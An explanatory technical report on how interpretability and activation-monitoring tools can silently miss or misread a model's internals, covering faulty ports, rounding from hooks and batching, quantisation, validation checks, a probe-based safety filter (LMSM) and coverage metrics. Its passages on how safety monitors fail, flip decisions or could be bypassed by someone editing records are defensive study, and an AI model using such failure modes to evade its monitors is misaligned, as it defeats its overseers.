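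A probe trained on those activations could do no better than chance. The researchers might have concluded that OLMo-3 does not represent the decision to ask at that token, when the fault was in their copy. They found the error with a test and excluded the model.

Later the researchers loaded OLMo-3 through software that wraps Hugging Face's code instead of rewriting it. The model now qualified for the study, because it asked needless questions on 90% of clear requests and acted on the rest. They also found a direction in its activations that controlled whether it asked or acted. The faulty port had shown neither the behavior nor the direction. OLMo-3 was one of five model families in which they found such a direction, and moving the activations along it turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into correct actions, depending on the family.

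TransformerBridge's `get_params` function could mislead researchers in a similar way. When it cannot find some of a model's weights, it returns zeros of the right shape instead of raising an error. Zeros are correct for a bias that the model doesn't have, but if the function fails to find a matrix that the model does have, they would wrongly suggest that the component does nothing.

Zavattari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to study Gemma 2 2B. Its developers had trained it on the residual stream of the original model, but the software Zavattari and colleagues used preprocessed the model's weights and changed the values in the stream. The autoencoder therefore received inputs unlike those in its training data.

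They found the mismatch by auditing the code after seeing that the autoencoder's reconstruction error was very high, at 8.65. But after they switched to the original values, the error was still 8.58. The measure divided the error by how much the activations varied between prompts, and the study used pairs of almost identical prompts. With so little variation, the result was large whether or not the inputs were right.

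The researchers replaced the measure with a relative error, which came to 0.18. They never measured how much the mismatch had affected their feature analysis, so nobody knows whether it was serious. Another difference remained, because the autoencoder's training data came from the base model, while the study used the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers knew about this difference and checked the reconstruction error before relying on the features.

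### Hooks that change the rounding

A hook can change the numbers a model computes, even when the code and weights are the originals. GPUs often calculate at high precision and round the result when they write it to memory. Bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128 between 1 and 2, and only multiples of 1/64 between 2 and 4.

Suppose a fused kernel computes 1.30 and then multiplies it by 3. It keeps the 1.30 at high precision and rounds only once, from 3.90 to 3.90625. If a hook reads the intermediate value, the GPU has to write it out, which rounds 1.30 to 1.296875. Multiplying that by 3 gives 3.890625, so the model continues with a slightly different number even though the hook wasn't meant to change anything.

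This is why Qwen3-0.6B's output changed when Yu and colleagues placed recording points on queries and keys, but not when they placed them on values. The likely reason is that Qwen3 normalises and rotates queries and keys right after computing them, which gives the compiler steps to combine. Values go straight to the attention kernel, so the GPU has to write them out anyway.

The reading is still accurate for the run that produced it. If an operator always serves the model with the same recording points, the readings and the behaviour come from the same computation. The mismatch arises when a researcher adds recording points for a study, then applies the findings to a model that runs without them. Changing which points are active can have the same effect, because Yu and colleagues' library leaves inactive points out of the compiled program.

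### Other requests in the batch

The numbers computed for one user's request can also depend on which other requests the engine processes at the same time, because those requests can change the order of additions. The order matters because computers round after each addition. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

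GPUs normally add long sums at higher precision, which makes rounding differences much smaller. But a kernel may split a sum differently for a large batch than for a small one, which changes the last digits of the activations.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on their probe-based safety filter. They sent each of 852 prompts to vLLM twice, while other requests constantly joined and left the batch. With the default kernels, the filter refused a prompt once and allowed it once in 0.8% to 6.3% of cases, or 7 to 54 prompts.

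vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode, in which a request's numbers do not depend on the rest of the batch. In this mode, all 5,964 pairs received matching decisions, so random sampling does not explain the earlier disagreements. The mode reduces throughput, and it was not available for Gemma-3-4B, the other model in the study.

Some of the changed decisions probably came from readings close to the probe's threshold. Others may have come from changes in the generated text. If two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The two responses then continue differently, so the probe is applied to different words.

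These changes are hard to see in averages. Zhang and colleagues switched on vLLM's default optimisations, including chunked prefill, which also changes the rounding. Their main measures of harmful responses and false refusals moved by at most 0.7 percentage points. A developer who compared only these rates could conclude that the two setups were equivalent, even though the decision changed for some requests.

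This matters when an auditor wants to explain why a filter allowed a particular response. Replaying the request alone, with the same weights and code, may produce a refusal. That difference would not show that the filter had malfunctioned or mixed up two users, because each decision in the test still relied on the request's own activations. The auditor needs a record from the original run to know what the filter measured.

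### The research copy and the served model

Researchers often study a model in Hugging Face's library or TransformerLens, while its users use it through an inference engine. The two versions may have the same name and start from the same weights, but several settings can make them differ.

The inspected copy may differ from the served model in numerical precision. TransformerBridge loads models in 32-bit arithmetic by default, whereas engines usually serve them in 16 bits or fewer. The extra precision can keep a researcher from reproducing what the served model did, because the copy may choose a different token where two were nearly tied.

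The input can also differ. Many models are designed to take a special token at the start of the text. According to the TransformerLens documentation, TransformerBridge adds this token by default when a user passes in text for analysis, even if the model was trained without one. When TransformerBridge generates text, it follows the tokenizer's settings instead. A researcher who generates a response and then analyses the same prompt could be studying an input with one extra token, which would shift every later position by one.

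If the user requests activations from the bridge along with the generated text, the bridge generates the text first, then runs the whole sequence through the model again and returns the activations from this extra pass. They can differ slightly from the activations that produced the text, because the model normally generates one token at a time but processes the finished text all at once, which can change the rounding. The rerun is close enough for many purposes. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors, for example, worked almost as well on a rerun as on the original.

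Quantisation usually makes a larger difference. It stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4, so that the model takes up less memory. A simple method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w / s)$$

Quantising with a step of 0.1 rounds the weights 0.23, −0.14 and 0.38 to 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. For the inputs 1, 2 and 1, the original weights give 0.33 and the quantised ones give 0.40, 21% more. Real methods choose the step size more carefully, and errors in different weights partly cancel out. But unlike the rounding errors in a busy batch, these errors are the same on every run, so averaging over many runs does not remove them.

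A probe trained on the original model may need a new threshold or new training data to work on the quantised one. Features that a researcher finds in one version may also be weaker in the other, and the researcher cannot measure the difference from the research copy alone.

Larson's April 2026 roadmap still listed quantised loading as a feature that TransformerBridge's maintainers had to document and test. The library's documentation now describes how to pass in a model that the user has already quantised with Hugging Face's tools. This helps only if the serving engine uses the same quantisation method and settings. Two 4-bit versions of a model can have different weights if their developers grouped or rounded them differently.

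Any step that converts a model for deployment can change its behaviour, so researchers should check that findings about the earlier version still hold for the converted one.

The engine can also introduce differences even when the weights match. It may use different kernels, and a tensor with a familiar name may hold something else. In vLLM's version of Llama, for example, a simple hook picks up the MLP output. Zhang and colleagues check the numbers from their vLLM filter against Hugging Face's library. They let users read a layer's output only in models where they have confirmed that vLLM's residual stream corresponds to Hugging Face's. At the time of their paper, Gemma 3 was the only such model.

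## Checks that expose a missing or false reading

Interpretability tools can miss part of a model without raising an error, so researchers need to test the readings. The simplest tests take a few lines of code and show whether a hook ran. Stronger tests can show that a complete set of readings came from the wrong tensor, the wrong token or another user's request.

### Counting hook calls

The easiest check is to compare how often each hook ran with how often it should have run. A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass, which also produces the first new token, and then runs once more for each further token. With a 50-token prompt and a 20-token answer, each module runs 20 times. If a researcher puts one hook in each of 32 layers, the hooks should run 640 times in total.

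Counting the vectors each hook receives can expose missing readings that counting calls would not. With a 50-token prompt and a 20-token answer, each hook should receive 69 vectors, because the model stops once it produces the last answer token and never processes it. If the first 40 prompt tokens were already in the engine's prefix cache, each hook would still run 20 times but would receive only 29 vectors.

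A count of hook calls can look right even when readings are missing. An engine may run the hooks on dummy inputs at startup, so the researcher should reset the counter just before the request. The researcher should also take the expected count from the model's configuration rather than the tool's own list of hooks. If a search by name finds only 16 of 32 attention blocks, all 16 hooks will run, and a tool that checks the count against its own list will report success.

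TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* describes a test for optional attention hooks, which stay idle unless the user turns them on. The test turns on each option in turn, runs a short text such as "The quick brown fox", and passes if the matching hook captures something in at least one layer. A model could pass even if a hook works in only one layer.

Another set of tests, in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure` module, checks that hooks exist, run and receive tensors of a compatible shape, "without comparing activation values". These tests miss a hook that reads from the wrong place if the tensor there has the same shape as the right one. The residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, for example, all have the same shape.

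### Comparing with the original model

A wrapped or rewritten copy of a model should give the same numbers as the original for the same input. Larson asks contributors of new TransformerLens adapters to run the library's test suite, which checks that the numbers match.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes a suite that first compares TransformerBridge with the Hugging Face original. The suite then compares the bridge with the older `HookedTransformer`, once with the original weights and once with processed ones, and scores the text that the bridge generates. Hugging Face's library doesn't return queries, keys or MLP outputs, so it can't serve as a direct reference for those hooks. `HookedTransformer` can, but it is a reimplementation of the model. If it and the bridge both label the same wrong tensor as the MLP output, their readings will agree and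 the comparison won't reveal the error.

Two copies rarely match to the last digit, so whoever compares them has to decide how large a difference to accept. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives limits based on the developers' experience with the library.

| Arithmetic and attention | Largest difference that rounding normally explains |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager attention | 0.00005 |
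| 32-bit, SDPA | 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager attention | 0.01 |

A bug that shifts the output by 0.001 would stand out in 32-bit arithmetic but look like rounding error in bfloat16. Developers should therefore compare the copies at high precision, even if the model normally runs at 16 bits.

If researchers still can't tell whether a difference comes from rounding, they can repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors shrink by a factor of about 100 million, so a rounding difference of 0.001 would fall to about 0.00000000001. A difference caused by a bug stays about the same size.

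The guide recommends locating the bug by comparing the two copies layer by layer to find the first place where they disagree. The first comparison uses a one-token prompt, because most adapter bugs already appear there. But a one-token prompt can't test the attention scores, since a softmax over a single score always gives 1. A mistake in the rotation or scaling will appear only with a longer prompt.

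A pass also means little unless the reader knows the tolerance. The TransformerLens function that compares all forward hooks has a default tolerance of 0.5, which the documentation describes as the fraction of mismatches allowed, so a copy could pass with nearly half of the comparisons failing. A separate test compares the most commonly used hooks, with a default tolerance of 0.02.

Nobody has run these tests on every supported model. By default, the batch tool in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module* takes the ten most downloaded unverified models for each architecture and checks them within the available memory. With 48 architectures, one run could cover at most 480 of about 9,000 models. Some test phases assume a transformer's hooks and weights, so they can't be run on state-space models, according to a source code comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage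 for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*. Some architectures are excluded from the suite and checked with other tests. Researchers can look up a model's status and verification date in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*.

The nnterp library includes its tests in the package and runs several of them whenever a user loads a model. Dumas explains that these tests check the shapes of module outputs, whether attention weights sum to one, whether changing a value affects the output, and whether the model still behaves correctly when the library skips layers.

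Testing at load time helps because an update to another library can break a tool that worked the day before. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning a tensor instead of a tuple containing one. Many researchers' scripts used `output[0]` to extract the tensor. With the new version, the same code would select the first prompt in the batch and drop the rest, without necessarily causing an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught it on the first day.

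Dumas calls these tests sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may remain. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* describes several ways users can get less protection than they expect. The library skips some tests if the user delays loading the weights. Users can also test an architecture on a toy model, which is faster but doesn't check the weights of the model they plan to study. The library warns users if nobody has run its tests with the installed versions of NNsight and Transformers.

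Two copies of a model can also disagree because they received different tokens. To check for this, Zavattari and colleagues compared how their generation and measurement software tokenised each prompt, and stopped the run if any token differed. This would catch an extra token at the start of the text, for example. An outside audit found that the check did not prove that the measurement used the original run's tokens, because the researchers hadn't saved them, though their software now saves them.

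Weight processing can change the residual stream without changing the predictions, so the hooks can return the wrong values even when the outputs match perfectly.

### Canary inputs

A canary is an input for which the researcher knows something about the correct reading in advance. The simplest kind is a pair of different prompts that must give different activations. This test exposed Zavattari and colleagues' faulty copy of OLMo-3. They then required every probe experiment to pass it, so the software stops if the activations are identical.

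Two prompts that differ in one word can also test where a reading comes from. Suppose the prompts are "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and each word is one token. The vectors at "is" must be identical before the first attention block, because the token and its position are the same. They should differ after that block, because attention can bring in information about the country. If they differ before it, the tool is reading a later site or the wrong token. If they never differ, attention isn't working or the hook is returning an old tensor.

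Zavattari and colleagues used pairs of prompts for a similar purpose. Both prompts in a pair had the same instruction, followed by different lists of items. At the last token of the instruction, the model has not yet processed the list, so both prompts must give identical activations. If a probe could distinguish the prompts at that token, the software would be reading from the wrong position or leaking information about the answer.

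Canaries are good at detecting when a component has failed completely, but they can miss a partial failure. If only one attention head in the model worked, two prompts could still give different vectors. Canaries also can't detect whether weight processing has changed the values. The processed version of Gemma 2 that Zavattari and colleagues used by mistake would have passed, because different prompts gave different activations in both versions.

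A researcher can check for readings that an engine has assigned to the wrong user by sending the same prompt twice while other requests start and finish, as Zhang and colleagues did. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, any difference between the two sets of readings is a sign of a fault. With the default kernels, the researcher has to allow for small rounding differences, which makes a subtle mix-up harder to detect.

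### Changing a value

If a hook reads a value that the model uses, changing that value should normally change the output. A TransformerLens test makes such a change through a hook and compares the effect with that in a reference copy, with a default tolerance of 0.002. nnterp changes the attention weights and checks that the model's output changes.

This test catches a hook that receives a correct copy but can't write back to the model. It also catches a hook that runs on a tensor that later code has replaced, a case TransformerLens' debugging guide describes. The reading may look reasonable, but the rest of the model no longer uses that tensor.

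When a researcher tests a hook by changing a value, the change has to be large enough to survive rounding. In bfloat16, adding 0.005 to 3 gives 3 again, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the hook was broken or that the value had no influence.

If changing a tensor changes the model's output, the tensor matters, but it may not be the one the researcher wanted. Changing either the MLP output or the residual stream will normally affect the model's predictions, so an effect doesn't show which one the hook reached. nnterp's documentation gives a subtler example, where a model transforms its attention weights after the hook reads them but before using them. The output would still respond to a change in the recorded weights, even though they were not the final ones. Users can print the relevant code to see where the hook sits.

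In a stricter test, the researcher predicts the new output. Suppose they record the residual stream at layer 12 for every token of the Italy prompt, then run the France prompt and replace its stream at that point with the recorded one. In a standard transformer, the later layers use only the stream and the token positions, so they should now give the same scores as in the original Italy run, apart from any rounding differences. If the hook had recorded and replaced the MLP output instead, the stream would still contain information about France from earlier layers, and the scores would normally differ. They would probably also differ if the tool had missed an important token.

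This works only at a site that carries everything the later layers need, so it can't verify a single attention head. The TorchLens library has a more general procedure, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *TorchLens*, designed to catch "silent errors" such as a tensor with the right shape but the wrong values. It works backwards from the model's known output:

1. Take the operation that produced the output and run it again on its saved inputs. The result should match.
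2. Replace those inputs with random numbers and run the operation again. The result should now be different, except in special cases such as multiplication by zero.
3. Treat each of the saved inputs as a new output, and repeat until only the model's original input is left.

The last step matters because some operations can produce the right output from a wrong input. Suppose the true input to a ReLU is −5 but the library has saved −3. The ReLU outputs 0 for both, so the first step misses the error. When the library moves back and reruns the operation that produced the input, it gets −5, which doesn't match the saved −3.

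Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran the procedure on more than 700 image models and on BERT and GPT-2. Its main drawback is that it needs every intermediate value, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. It also checks values only between operations, so it can miss those computed inside one. If a model calls a fused attention function, for example, the library can rerun the function and get the right output without recording the attention weights.

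According to its project page, TorchLens doesn't work with models that have gone through `torch.compile`, TorchScript or `torch.export`. It stops with an error or gives a warning. A researcher can use TorchLens to validate the ordinary Python version of a model, but needs another check for the compiled version that users receive.

### Adding up the residual stream

In a standard transformer, each attention block and each MLP adds one vector to the residual stream. If a tool has recorded all of these vectors, they should add up to the final stream. For one token, the gap is:

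$$r = h_{\text{final}} - \Big(h_{\text{emb}} + \sum_{l}\,(o_l + m_l)\Big)$$

Here $h_{\text{emb}}$ is the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and $h_{\text{final}}$ is the stream after the last layer. The attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$ are $o_l$ and $m_l$. If the record is complete, the gap is zero apart from rounding error.

The following example has two layers and two entries in each vector.

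| Source | Vector added | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 1 attention | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Layer 1 MLP | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Layer 2 attention | (0, −1) | (2, 2) |
| Layer 2 MLP | (2, 0) | (4, 2) |

If the tool misses the first MLP, the recorded vectors add up to (3, 1), but the final stream is (4, 2). The gap of (1, 1) is the missing vector, so the check reveals the loss and recovers the value. If several vectors were missing, the gap would give only their sum.

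The check also catches some readings taken from the wrong place. If a researcher recorded the stream after attention in layer 1 rather than the attention output, they would have (1, 2) instead of (0, 2), and the total would be (5, 2). The gap of (−1, 0) is the negative of the embedding, because the researcher has counted it twice.

Errors can cancel in the total. If the tool swapped the two attention outputs, all five vectors would still add up to (4, 2). Recording the stream after each layer would expose the swap. Layer 1 changes the stream by (1, 3), but with the wrong attention output, its recorded vectors would add up to (1, 0).

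The sum check works only if the vectors are recorded independently of the streams they are compared with. Hugging Face's library doesn't return the MLP output, so TransformerLens' debugging guide suggests calculating it from the difference between hidden states. This is useful for comparing two copies of a model. But if a researcher fills in a missing vector by subtraction and then runs the sum check, the vectors will add up even if the attention output was wrong, because the subtraction moves the error into the MLP output.

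Some models need a different sum. Gemma models multiply the embedding by a constant before the first layer, so a sum that uses the embedding from before that step won't match the stream. Other models normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, so the researcher has to record the normalised vector. In 16-bit arithmetic, the stream also loses a little precision at every addition. To get a close match, the researcher should repeat the additions in the same order and at the same precision as the model.

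The sum check cannot detect a missing attention pattern. The model adds only the attention block's output to the stream, and many different patterns can produce the same output, so the check passes even if the tool recorded no attention weights.

The same is true of queries, keys, MLP activations and a router's choice of experts. To check any of these, the researcher has to recompute the block's output from them and compare it with the recorded output.

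### Checking every request

A test on a few prompts can show that a tool works in a particular setup, but it can't show that the tool captured a user's request an hour later. Zhang and colleagues' Language Model Security Modules (LMSM), which runs their safety filter in vLLM, addresses this problem by checking the capture once before the server accepts requests and again for every request.

The operator first declares which activations the filter needs, which tokens it should read and when it should decide. Zhang and colleagues tested two schedules, one with a single decision after 64 generated tokens and one with a new decision after every token.

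At startup, LMSM checks that each capture is attached to the declared module, that the vectors have the declared width, and that the capture ran while the engine was starting. It also compares the engine's settings with a list of supported configurations. If any check fails, the server doesn't start, and LMSM reports which condition failed.

LMSM's in-graph capture copies activations to a fixed buffer, which keeps its old contents if a capture fails to run. To detect such stale readings, the GPU writes the current step number to a second buffer whenever it copies the activations. LMSM then compares that number with the one the CPU expects. If the capture didn't run, the number will be out of date.

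LMSM also keeps an execution record for each request. For every token that the filter must read, the record shows whether the activations arrived in the step that processed the token. It also shows whether each decision happened on schedule. When the request ends, LMSM assigns it one of the following outcomes, checking them in the order shown.

| Outcome | Condition | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
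| Failed | a required reading is missing, or a decision that was due did not take place | a fixed refusal |
| Not reached | the answer ended before a scheduled decision | the answer or a refusal, as the operator chose in advance |
| Completed | every declared reading and decision took place | whatever the filter decided |

If a decision is scheduled at token 64 but the answer ends after 40 tokens, the outcome is "not reached". If the activations for one of those 40 tokens are missing, the outcome is "failed". Without this distinction, an operator might mistake a broken capture for an ordinary short answer. Zhang and colleagues checked 5,704 requests for short answers, and LMSM marked all those that ended early, and no others, as "not reached".

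### Removing readings on purpose

Zhang and colleagues tested the startup check by trying to run LMSM in 11 unsupported configurations, including a compiled model without the capture. The check blocked startup in all 11.

They then bypassed the startup check to test whether the execution record alone would catch a fault. They removed the capture from 384 requests and a single reading from another 32. All 416 failed closed, meaning the user received only the fixed refusal. Other requests in the same batches were unaffected.

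Deleting one reading is the more demanding test, because a tool that only checked whether a request had any readings would miss the deletion. Both faults leave a gap that can be counted using the execution record. The record doesn't contain the activations' values, so it wouldn't reveal a capture that copied the wrong tensor with the right width, and the outcome could still be "completed". LMSM reduces this risk by restricting which sites an operator can use.

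Zhang and colleagues also tested whether LMSM kept each request's readings separate. They limited answers to 512 tokens so that requests would finish often and new ones would take over their rows. In each of the 14 runs with the probe-based filter, new requests took over rows more than 1,500 times. Across 37,488 requests, including those in runs with other types of filter, they found no readings or decisions that reached the wrong request.

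LMSM prevents mix-ups between requests by storing data under each request's identifier and clearing it when a new request arrives. In the researchers' continuous-batching test with the filter that decides after every token, removing these two precautions changed 904 of 1,704 decisions.

The execution record did not catch this fault under the every-token schedule. It did catch it under the schedule with a single decision at token 64, where the affected requests had missing readings or decisions and therefore failed closed. This is probably because the single-decision schedule requires readings from fixed ranges of tokens, so data from a previous request leaves a visible gap. A running summary has no such requirement and can include another user's data without any sign of it. The record exposes mix-ups only if the schedule is strict enough, so the software still needs to store the data correctly.

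### The limits of a completed record

A "completed" outcome means that LMSM captured what the operator declared, which may be a small part of the computation. The probe-based filter for Qwen3-4B reads only the input to the layer 24 MLP. With the schedule that decides at token 64, a 1,000-token answer can have a "completed" record even though the filter evaluated none of the last 936 tokens. LMSM currently captures only one activation site per filter, so adding a second layer would require changing the software.

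The guarantees also apply only to supported configurations. LMSM supports vLLM 0.19, but not speculative decoding or models split across GPUs by tensor or pipeline parallelism. This rules out many of the largest models, which don't fit on one GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on models of about 4 billion parameters and measured the overhead on models of up to 32 billion.

LMSM assumes that the operator is honest and that nobody has tampered with the model, the engine or the filter. This is reasonable for a company looking for faults in its own monitoring, but it makes LMSM less useful to an outside auditor, because someone who controls the server could change the software or edit its records. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a version that puts the part that releases responses, along with its records, in trusted hardware. This could let a provider prove to users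 which checks a response had passed.

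## Measuring and reporting how much of a model was inspected

A tool can pass every check in the previous section and still record very little of the model. Coverage is the share of a model's computation that a tool recorded, measured over stated sites, tokens and inputs. This percentage depends heavily on what the researcher counts.

### What coverage is a fraction of

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a tool's documentation lists ten values for each layer: the normalised input, the query, the key, the value, the attention pattern, the attention output, the residual stream after attention, the MLP activations, the MLP output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. That makes 320 sites. A researcher runs a 500-token prompt and records only the last token's residual stream at the end of each layer.

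The recording covers 32 of 320 sites (10%) at one of 500 tokens (0.2%). If each site at each token counts as one reading, the recording contains 32 of 160,000 possible readings, or 0.02%.

A colleague records the same 32 sites at all 500 tokens. The share of sites is still 10%, but in a standard transformer these readings, together with the prompt and the weights, are enough to recompute the other nine values in every layer. Stream readings at the last token alone directly determine only the normalised input, query, key and value at that token, because everything later in the layer also depends on the other 499 tokens.

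| Residual stream recorded at | Sites | Tokens | Readings | Readings available after recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the last token | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| every token | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The last column can mislead, even though it looks like the most useful one. Someone who kept only the prompt and the weights could rerun the model and claim 100% coverage without having recorded any values. A rerun can differ slightly from the original run, so a coverage figure should report recorded and recomputable values separately.

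The share of sites also depends on how finely the tool's author divided the model. If each layer has 32 attention heads and the documentation lists a separate pattern for each, the layer has 41 named values instead of ten. The same recording then covers 2.4% of sites.

Counting arithmetic avoids the problem of names, but the result depends on prompt length. In a simple layer whose stream has 4,096 entries and whose MLP is four times as wide, attention scores account for about 1% of the multiplications at token 500. At token 50,000 they account for 34%, because the model has to compare that token with a hundred times as many keys. The same gap in a tool that cannot read attention scores therefore looks trivial on a short prompt and serious on a long one.

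In a deployed system, coverage also depends on which requests are recorded. Yu and colleagues' best-effort policy stops recording some requests when the server is busy, so a monitor could read every chosen site at every token of the requests it records and still have no data on a fifth of users. A single average percentage would not show whether a particular user's requests were recorded.

Effect on the output is probably the measure closest to what an auditor wants, since a value matters more if removing it changes the model's answer. But this measure requires an experiment on every value, and the results can change with the prompt.

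Besides counting the values they record, researchers need to say which values they tested by changing them and which they can explain. A study could record all 320 sites in a model, test 20 of them and explain two.

### Values tested by intervention

Researchers usually test a value with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace one component's output with the same component's output on another prompt, and measure how the answer changes. Swapping the residual stream between the France and Italy prompts in the previous section was an example.

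A researcher who patches each of the 320 sites in turn has not tested any of the 51,040 pairs of sites, so they may not know whether the effect of one component changes when another component changes.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which of these interactions patching one site at a time can miss. In an example based on their construction, component A feeds component B, each outputs a single number, and B computes $2A + 1$. Normally A is 0, so B is 1. One hypothesis is that the model's answer is $B$. Another is that it is $B + A(B - 2A - 1)$.

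| Experiment | A | B | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Patch A and hold B at its normal value | 3 | 1 | 1 | −17 |

When the researcher patches only A, the model recomputes B as $2A + 1$, so the bracket is zero. When they patch only B, A is zero. The extra term is therefore zero in every single-site experiment, whatever values the researcher chooses, and only the last two rows distinguish the hypotheses.

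Kadu and colleagues calculate how common such hidden terms are when the possible mechanisms are polynomials of degree at most three. With $k$ sites, a cubic polynomial has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ independent coefficients, but single-site patching can determine only $1 + 3k$ combinations of them.

| Sites | Coefficients | Combinations that single-site patching determines | Share it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
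| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |
| 10 | 286 | 31 | 89.2% |

The paper gives the figures for two and five sites, and the figure in the last row comes from the same formula. These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that each site is a single number and that each connection is affine, which means that B moves along a straight line as A changes. Only terms of degree five or higher can go unobserved if the connection is one of the normalisation steps that the paper analyses, and no polynomial term can if it is a softmax or a gate.

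Real models were less extreme in 185 runs on pairs of attention outputs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. No cubic interaction was completely invisible to single-site patching, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both sites. The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data, and many runs shared prompts, so the count describes these runs rather than language models in general.

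The paper also proposes a direct test that needs no assumption about polynomials. The researcher measures the effect of changing B twice, once with A at its normal value and once with A changed, and subtracts:

$$T = \big[Y(A', B') - Y(A', B_0)\big] - \big[Y(A_0, B') - Y(A_0, B_0)\big]$$

$Y$ is the model's answer, the subscript 0 marks normal values, and the primes mark replacements. In the example, changing B from 1 to 5 raises the answer by 4 when A is normal. When A is 3, the same change again raises the answer by 4 under the first hypothesis, so $T = 0$. Under the second, it raises the answer by 16, from −17 to −1, so $T = 12$.

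Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a well-known circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) in GPT-2 small. This circuit completes a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. "Name Mover" heads copy that name to the output, while "S-Inhibition" heads make them attend less to the repeated name. Changing an S-Inhibition head changed the effect of a Name Mover by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the single-site measurement remained fairly accurate. Individual combinations could change the effect more, with the largest change reaching 17.4% in the median run.

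A replication on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. But numerical noise prevented a comparison with heads outside the circuit, and the researchers still call the result exploratory. The test also set the Name Mover's output to chosen values, so it could not show whether S-Inhibition heads change what a Name Mover writes.

Interactions between sites may therefore be small in many circuits, but patching one site at a time is a poor way to check. Researchers who report that they patched every site should also report how many pairs they patched together.

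### Values explained

Each feature of a sparse autoencoder should ideally have a recognisable meaning, but together the features rarely reproduce an activation exactly. The part they miss is the reconstruction error. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measure it as a fraction of the activation's average squared length:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x \rVert^2\big]}$$

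Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat x$ is the autoencoder's version of it. If $x$ is (3, 4) and $\hat x$ is (3, 2), the error is 4/25, or 0.16. Der and colleagues report a similar error, 0.162, for an ordinary autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active at each token.

The figure holds only for the kind of activation the researchers tested. Der and colleagues also averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained a second autoencoder on the averages.

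| Autoencoder trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on turn averages |
|---|---|---|
| single tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| turn averages | 1.799 | 0.097 |

On single tokens, the second autoencoder's error is above 1, the error from always outputting zeros, so using it is worse than using no autoencoder. A report that gave only its best figure, 0.097, would badly mislead anyone planning to use it on single tokens.

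A low error also doesn't show that the features capture the property an auditor cares about. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The single-token autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, and none marked the answer as wrong, whereas the features for turn averages did. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand because the contrast was clear, so it shows only that such a miss can happen.

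Attribution graphs trace how features influence each other and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs from sparse features. The largest transcoder had an error of about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with that transcoder, small errors built up from layer to layer, and the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out ones where the model was very confident.

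To study one prompt exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP output that the features miss. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which influences later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where it came from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the corrected model behaves identically to the original, but only on the input it was built for. This match shows that the researchers added the errors back correctly, but it doesn't measure how much the features explain.

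Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The *completeness* score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that influence the output most. The *replacement* score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

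The replacement score is usually lower than completeness because a path doesn't count toward it if any of its steps starts at an error node. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.80. The replacement score is then $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if every traced path has two steps, and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ if every path has four.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for one example graph. With the cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the drop. On a different prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

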